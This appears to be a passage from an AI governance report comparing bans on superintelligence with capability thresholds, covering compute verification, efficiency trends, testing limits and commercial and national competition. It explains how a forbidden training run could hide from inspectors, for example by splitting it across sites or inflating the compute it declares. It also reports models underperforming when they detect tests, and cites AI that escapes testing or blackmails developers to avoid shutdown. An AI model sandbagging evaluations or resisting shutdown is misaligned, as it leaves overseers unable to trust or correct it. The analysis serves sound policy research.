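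Inspectors could count the chips at the data centres, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody moved any between visits. Nuclear arms treaties have included similar monitoring.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing, because training a model and answering users' questions consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to tell them apart:

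- **Re-running the work.** The operator keeps a detailed log of each training run, including saved copies of the unfinished model. A data centre that both sides trust repeats short segments and checks that the results match. The log contains some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to be sure that nothing could leak.
- **Slowing the connections.** Engineers divide the chips into "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. A pod can still answer questions, since text takes up little bandwidth. But chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the pods could not easily combine for a large run. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code.
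- **Matching power use.** An inspector watches the chips do permitted work and records how much electricity and network traffic they use. Later readings should look similar. Without such a baseline, a cheat could disguise training by running it slightly less efficiently.
- **Attaching a monitor.** A small secure computer sits beside each chip in a sealed box. It records or restricts what the chip does, and the box disables the chip if anyone tampers with it.

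Finally, people who work on a forbidden project can report it. Governments could offer them asylum and a safe way to contact inspectors, who could also interview staff. Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument would detect, such as a laboratory ignoring a loosely worded safety promise. But they may not come forward in time. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector 14 years after the treaty banning it took effect.

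Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each method and estimate how long governments would need to design and introduce it:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Slow connections between pods | High | Under 1 year |
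| Matching power use to permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Sealed monitors beside chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably overcome the obstacles in a year. They have low confidence in most of these ratings, which assume that governments would respond to AI risk as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A high rating is therefore not evidence that China and the United States would let each other's inspectors into their data centres. If governments granted that much access, Scher and Thiergart think they could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because an inspector who can read the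 code has less need for sealed monitors and trusted data centres.

### Where a forbidden run could hide

Inspectors would add up the work they had confirmed and check that the remaining computing capacity was too small for a forbidden run, because they will never be able to verify every calculation.

The MIRI draft treaty forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and its figures imply that an H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 95% of that work, the remaining 5% could hide a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is over the limit. Inspectors would have to confirm more than 96% to rule out a forbidden run, and a larger share if the operator could spread the run over several months.

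Even an honest operator might find it difficult to account for all the computation its chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they can perform more operations than the training run needs. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator reports a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest operator could claim a similar gap and use the extra operations for something else.

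A government could also split a forbidden training run among many sites, for example by putting 5,000 H100s in each of 20 data centres instead of 100,000 in one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government set on cheating could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more. Each site would need about six megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than ten megawatts. This weakens Miotti's argument that advanced AI requires an industrial process too large to hide. Satellites can spot a giant data centre but would struggle to pick out 20 ordinary ones, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips.

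Slow connections between pods would make it harder to split a run, but only if the limit is high. A single pod of 128 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 25 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in three months, so a run of that size would not need to exchange data between pods.

### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

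Suppose governments ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations because a developer needs that many to give a model some dangerous ability. As researchers improve their methods, developers will need fewer operations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the speed of this improvement in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts the results of many AI tests on a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their estimate as about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, two years later. Governments would have to lower the limit to that level just to keep forbidding the same ability.

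Other estimates are lower. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, although that figure comes from the falling price of running models and not from training them. The choice makes an enormous difference within a few years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
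|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.22 times | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The MIRI draft would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored. At the highest rate, that many chips could complete a forbidden run in nine days by the fifth year. The cap would stop preventing forbidden runs much sooner, since after two years 16 H100s could reach the lowered limit in about eight months.

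Cheaper chips make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of 7.8 each year, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million two years later.

But these calculations may overstate how far the limit would have to fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and only about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit does not. If future progress is similar, someone restricted to small training runs will benefit much less from it than a company with a huge data centre. A ban that also restricted research, as the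 MIRI draft would, might slow progress further, but progress could speed up if AI systems took over more of the research.

Political pressure may lead regulators to raise the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, points out that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. They might therefore raise it to reduce their workload just when they need to lower it to keep up with efficiency gains.

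### What the Claude figures show about compute

Training compute is already an unreliable guide to capability at Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, these included models that advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have allowed all of these models.

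McCandlish also said that people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models need. Outside analysts made this mistake even though they had been studying the models closely and had no reason to skew their estimates, so a compute limit would be hard to enforce from public information. Inspectors would need the company's records and a way to confirm them.

Pachocki's proposal to base limits on pre-training loss would avoid part of this problem, since loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. But pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the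 same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended.

Loss would also be hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the text each company measures it on and on how its software splits that text into pieces. Even a perfect measurement would not show which abilities a model has. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to emerge when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A government that wanted to ban a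 particular ability would therefore have to guess where to set the loss limit.

### What a capability test can establish

The alternative is to test the model itself. An inspector would first need to know that the developer had supplied the same model it uses every day. A secure part of the chip could calculate a short code from the model's weights, which would change if anyone altered them. Matching codes from the test and from everyday use would show that the model was the same. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory and expect a working version to take one to four years, though a government with access to the chips might be able to fake the result.

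It is much harder to tell whether the test measures what it should. METR estimates how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks an AI model can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a law had banned models that could complete 24-hour tasks, this estimate could not have established whether the model was legal.

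Anthropic has had the same difficulty with biology. When it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results did not show that the risk was high.

A more realistic experiment did not resolve the question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling the results for individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models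 slightly hindered novices, to 2.62. Developers had released more capable models by the time the results came out.

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers did not find the right prompt or give it the right tools, or because its developer trained it to underperform. A model that detects a test may also underperform without having been trained to. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system is not doing this.

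Reassuring results are also harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. In Anthropic's automated checks, its larger recent models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. The lower scores may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase.

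Verification also depends on what the developer lets outside assessors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released that November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. International inspectors would face a more serious version of this problem, since the best evidence that a country had built a forbidden system might also teach others how to build one.

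### What experts think of red lines and thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly experts agreed or disagreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part, though not everyone answered every question.

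No statement won more agreement than the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which averaged 1.56. Yet the experts were least enthusiastic about the kind of limit that is easiest to verify:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds, which take safeguards into account | 1.13 |
| There should be red lines, which apply regardless of safeguards | 1.01 |
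| There should be thresholds based on training compute | 0.28 |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and judge | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |

The experts supported red lines almost as strongly as capability thresholds, so the survey does not strongly favor either side of the debate. They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by compute. Experts from companies slightly opposed using compute even to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The survey is also two years old and predates most of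 the evidence about testing described here.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and the rest of the industry. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. A red line here meant any limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so it could be a ban or a threshold.

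Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may not matter, and "autonomous self-improvement", which does matter, is hard to define. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unacceptable surveillance. A red line could also take effect too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use.

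Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they had automated. This would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but it would make any kind of limit easier to verify, because outside testers cannot check a model they do not know about. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models for themselves.

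Field and colleagues did not choose the researchers at random, and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons the researchers gave than for how many held each view.

### Which rule each difficulty hurts more

Inspectors would find it easier to police a ban on all large training runs than a conditional safety threshold, because any large run they found would breach the ban. Under a threshold, they would also have to check whether the developer had permission, whether the model was the one that testers had approved, and whether its safeguards were still working. The last check means monitoring every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres. Secret training would undermine either rule, but a threshold gives developers a legal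 way to proceed, so fewer of them have a reason to train in secret.

An outdated compute limit does more damage when it defines a ban than when it selects models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only for selection, and updating the limit as technology changes. If regulators set the limit too low, selection requires the developers of some harmless models to run extra tests, while a ban stops them from building those models at all, so each reduction in a ban's limit will create more opponents. If governments avoid that opposition by leaving the limit unchanged, the ban will eventually permit the ability it was meant to prevent.

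Ambiguous tests are a bigger problem for a threshold than for a ban, because a threshold usually requires testers to judge both whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. If testers get each judgement right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get both right only 81% of the time. A ban on large training runs requires neither judgement. The harm from ambiguity also depends on who has the burden of proof. A law that let developers proceed until someone showed that the risk was high would not have required the safeguards that Anthropic introduced as a precaution in May 2025.

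Models that recognise tests and companies that keep evidence secret weaken a safety threshold more than a limit on hardware. An inspector can count the chips used to train a model however the model behaves during tests, and without learning how it works. But a tester checking a safety threshold needs access to the model itself, and often to its inner workings.

Only a ban written as a limit on hardware has these advantages. It would do well on Finke's criterion of verifiability, but it would become less accurate each year. The British and American bills instead define superintelligence by what it can do. This definition covers the dangerous capabilities themselves, but prosecutors would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as the officials who administer a threshold.

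## How commercial and national competition acts on bans and thresholds

Good inspections will not stop a company from breaking a rule if it expects to gain more than it risks. Competition makes violations more likely, because a company that observes a limit may lose customers to a rival that ignores it.

### Two companies and one limit

Suppose two AI companies are subject to the same limit. The table shows what one of them earns, depending on what both do.

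| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Company breaks the limit | 4 | 1 |

The company earns 1 more by breaking the limit, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both break it and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result. If a regulator detects a breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *pF*, and both companies keep the limit if *pF* is greater than 1. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if the regulator detects half of all breaches, and above 10 if it detects a tenth.

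The same reasoning applies to a ban and a threshold, but with different numbers. A company that breaks a ban gains everything the forbidden system can earn. Under a threshold, it could sell the same system lawfully with safeguards, so cheating saves it only the money and time the safeguards take. But inspectors are more likely to notice a forbidden training run than safeguards that are slightly too weak. Suppose breaking the ban gains a company 3 units and inspectors catch 60% of breaches, while breaking the threshold gains it 0.5 units and they catch 10%. Either rule then needs a penalty above 5 units to deter cheating.

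If the system became twice as valuable, the ban would need a penalty above 10, while the threshold would still need only 5 unless safeguards or delays also became more expensive. Competition therefore weakens a ban faster than a threshold when it mainly raises the value of the forbidden system. If nobody can build the required safeguards, the threshold works as a ban and loses this advantage.

Delays already put AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

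A fine cannot take more from a company than it owns. If the company expects superintelligence to make it many times richer, even the threat of bankruptcy may not deter it. This is one argument for the prison sentences in the British and American bills.

Companies that compete for years have another reason to keep a limit, which is that breaking it can lead their rivals to break it too. Suppose two companies will each abandon the limit permanently once the other breaks it. If the first to break it gains 1 unit that year but loses 2 in every later year, a company does better by keeping the limit when the chance that the competition continues from one year to the next is above one third. This works only if companies can see each other's breaches and expect to go on competing. The first company to build superintelligence might put all its rivals out of business, leaving none to retaliate.

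### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which could use them to design weapons. For civilian buyers in those countries, the limit in 1996 was 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) records that the president raised it to 28,000 in August 2000, the fifth revision of the computer export rules since 1993. In January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002), about 27 times the 1996 limit.

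Readily available computers had made the old limits hard to defend. By 1999 people had linked them into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set the following year. A government laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Some buyers also broke the rules, and GAO (1998) mentions 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

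Foreign competition was another argument for raising the limit. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that the Bush administration expected other countries to sell such machines if American companies could not.

Congress had tried to slow these increases. A 1997 law required the president to explain each one in a report covering whether foreign suppliers sold comparable computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and the effect on national security, but the limits rose even when the reports fell short. In 2000 GAO found the reports inadequate, and it found the 2002 increase "not adequately justified". In 2006 the president changed both the limit and the formula for measuring speed, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report still did not fully meet the requirements.

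The same system contained something close to a ban. The government "essentially prohibited" sales of fast computers to a fourth group of countries, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, and left that rule alone when it raised the other limits in August 2000. This is weak evidence that bans withstand competition better than thresholds do, because the United States already had trade embargoes against those three countries. American companies therefore had few sales to lose there, while China was a much larger market.

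Technical change, as well as commercial interests, pushed the computer limit up. Keeping the 1996 limit would eventually have required licences for ordinary office machines, and government experts told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. With a compute limit on AI, commercial interests would still favour an increase, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower the limit.

### Why CFC producers came to support a phase-out

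Competition can also help a ban. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted broad controls for years. It largely stopped developing substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation looked possible again. In 1986 it endorsed international limits.

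DuPont could afford to switch to supporting a ban on CFCs because they brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it had the expertise to make replacements. The replacements were more expensive, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. A ban would create a market for the replacements and stop rivals from undercutting DuPont with CFCs.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Members allowed narrow exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. They also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, which reduced the advantage of staying out.

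In this case a partial limit led to a near-total ban, the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. The producers' interests were only part of the reason, because new evidence of damage to the ozone layer also pushed governments to act. The ban did not end all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect this undeclared, illegal production by measuring the atmosphere, but inspectors of AI laboratories have no comparable method.

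### Whether any AI company would gain from a ban

An AI company in DuPont's position would sell a substitute for superintelligence, most obviously ordinary AI, that became more valuable once superintelligence was illegal. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. Under a ban, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and save the cost of training much larger ones.

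A company that has fallen behind might gain more, because the leaders would have to stop while it caught up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) estimates that Meta's freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

So far, none of the leading developers seems to want this bargain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of Anthropic's competitors, though it doesn't include a ban either.

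Investors are one source of commercial pressure. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Anthropic, put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. That is about 23 times the annual revenue rate reported in August. Investors were paying for growth, and many presumably expect much of it to come from more capable models.

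A threshold could put some AI companies in a position closer to DuPont's. A company with unusually good safeguards would benefit from a law requiring them, because its competitors would have to buy or develop their own. It would not gain a comparable advantage from an outright ban.

### Debt, shares and election money

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Its Financial Stability Report called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A ban that reduced those profits, or a strict threshold that companies failed to meet for several years, could hurt lenders and pension savers who had never chosen to invest in AI.

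Anthropic also has large spending commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of criticisms of the company that includes its deals for $500 billion of computing power. A company that has promised to pay for that much computing power needs revenue even while it holds back a model.

Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Its shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay announcing the training delay. The rise gives no sign that investors punish every delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence, especially after a volatile first week, and a permanent ban would test investors much more than a delay.

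Companies and their owners also spend money on politics. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main groups in the November midterms:

| Group | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, backed in part by Anthropic | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

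The second group backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not show that its money worked better. Two of its races were still undecided when the figures appeared. In a New York primary, Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

Campaign spending had limits in the US midterms. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections and the crypto industry spent $166 million, with little to show for it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI groups changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters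 said AI would do society more harm than good.

Both AI groups promote the technology and get most of their money from the tech industry. They fought over how strictly to regulate AI, and neither was working for a ban on superintelligence. Public concern favors prohibitionists, but the lack of support from these groups could matter when lawmakers turn voters' general unease into a specific rule.

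### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and former White House AI chief, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. After Amodei published his November plan, Sacks wrote that the capture "could not be more obvious", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

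The charge could hold even if Amodei is sincere. In remarks quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks conceded that Anthropic might have ideological motives but argued that a permit system "plays into the hands of the big companies." Tests and audits have fixed costs. If these came to $20 million a year, they would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate and 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Sacks also said that large laboratories can spread the cost over a single family of models, while other businesses use many small custom ones.

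Townhall, a conservative opinion site, cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years. An AI agency might similarly protect the companies it was supposed to control, especially if its experts came from organisations with ties to those companies. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

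He also sees a gap between what Amodei says and what his lobbyists do. Some of the evidence comes from people who want stricter rules. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law, and a critic of the company objected that it made blocking a model extremely hard for the federal government. But Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed.

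Sacks asks why the leading AI companies need a law at all. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI in September, "You guys are the frontier." He argues that if their models frighten them, they can agree not to build superintelligence.

Amodei has a good answer to the concern about small companies. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading developers while helping smaller competitors. Amodei's June framework would exempt companies below high thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. Meta, which Townhall considers the most exposed competitor, made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. It has more reason to worry that an agency would refuse to approve downloadable models, since a developer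 cannot recall them after release.

Amodei also writes, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz, that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. This answers Townhall's complaint that his September essay ignored liability, which costs a company more as its products do more damage.

Sacks suggests that the two leading companies slow down by themselves, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, and Google could overtake both if they did. Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company can still slow down by itself for a few weeks, as Anthropic has done.

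Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, accepts that large companies can often afford regulation more easily than small ones, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Inspecting a restaurant is much simpler than testing a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that regulation does not necessarily destroy competition.

Sacks's argument is weakest on the cost to small companies and strongest on who would run the system. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of company influence by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. That danger is greater for a threshold than for a ban, because each approval is worth money to the company that receives it. But a ban could also help the leading companies stay ahead if it stopped all larger training runs and let companies keep their existing models.

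The airline example also shows that capture does not always loosen rules. The board kept its barrier to new airlines for decades because existing airlines benefited from it. Captured regulators might therefore keep a limit on AI for a long time but apply it mainly to newcomers.

### Competition between countries

Rival governments are in the same position as the two companies in the game, except that no regulator can fine the United States or China. President Trump has argued for looser rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, and that argument would be stronger against a ban that only the United States obeyed.

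How much pressure national competition puts on bans and thresholds depends on what China would do if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and use some of the same training material. If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might stay the same or widen.

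ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, China would gain less by continuing alone than the usual argument assumes. This supports a temporary slowdown or a threshold, but it applies much less to a ban lasting decades, during which China could develop its own methods and build more chips.

An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of this problem. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that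 agreement.

Other governments have made more written commitments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year.

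| Initiative | Ban | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi talks | None in writing | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |
| Paris Call | None | None for building or releasing a model |
| Guterres's request | None | None yet |

Bessent's version would let armed forces use AI in decisions as long as a person took part, so it places a condition on that use. China's phrase, "always under human control", would go much further if taken literally, because it would forbid superintelligence as Miotti defines it. Neither government has drawn that conclusion.

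Signatories to the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so a company could find a dangerous ability in testing and still release the model without breaking any limit in the Call. The missing signatures also make it less effective against competitive pressure. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic followed it perfectly, they would still have to worry about Google, and France and Canada cannot make commitments for the two countries that lead in AI.

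The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has come closer to describing a capability ban. In his September call for red lines, which Stanciuc reported, he said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". He addressed the call to the countries that develop AI or supply its parts, but he cannot impose limits on them.
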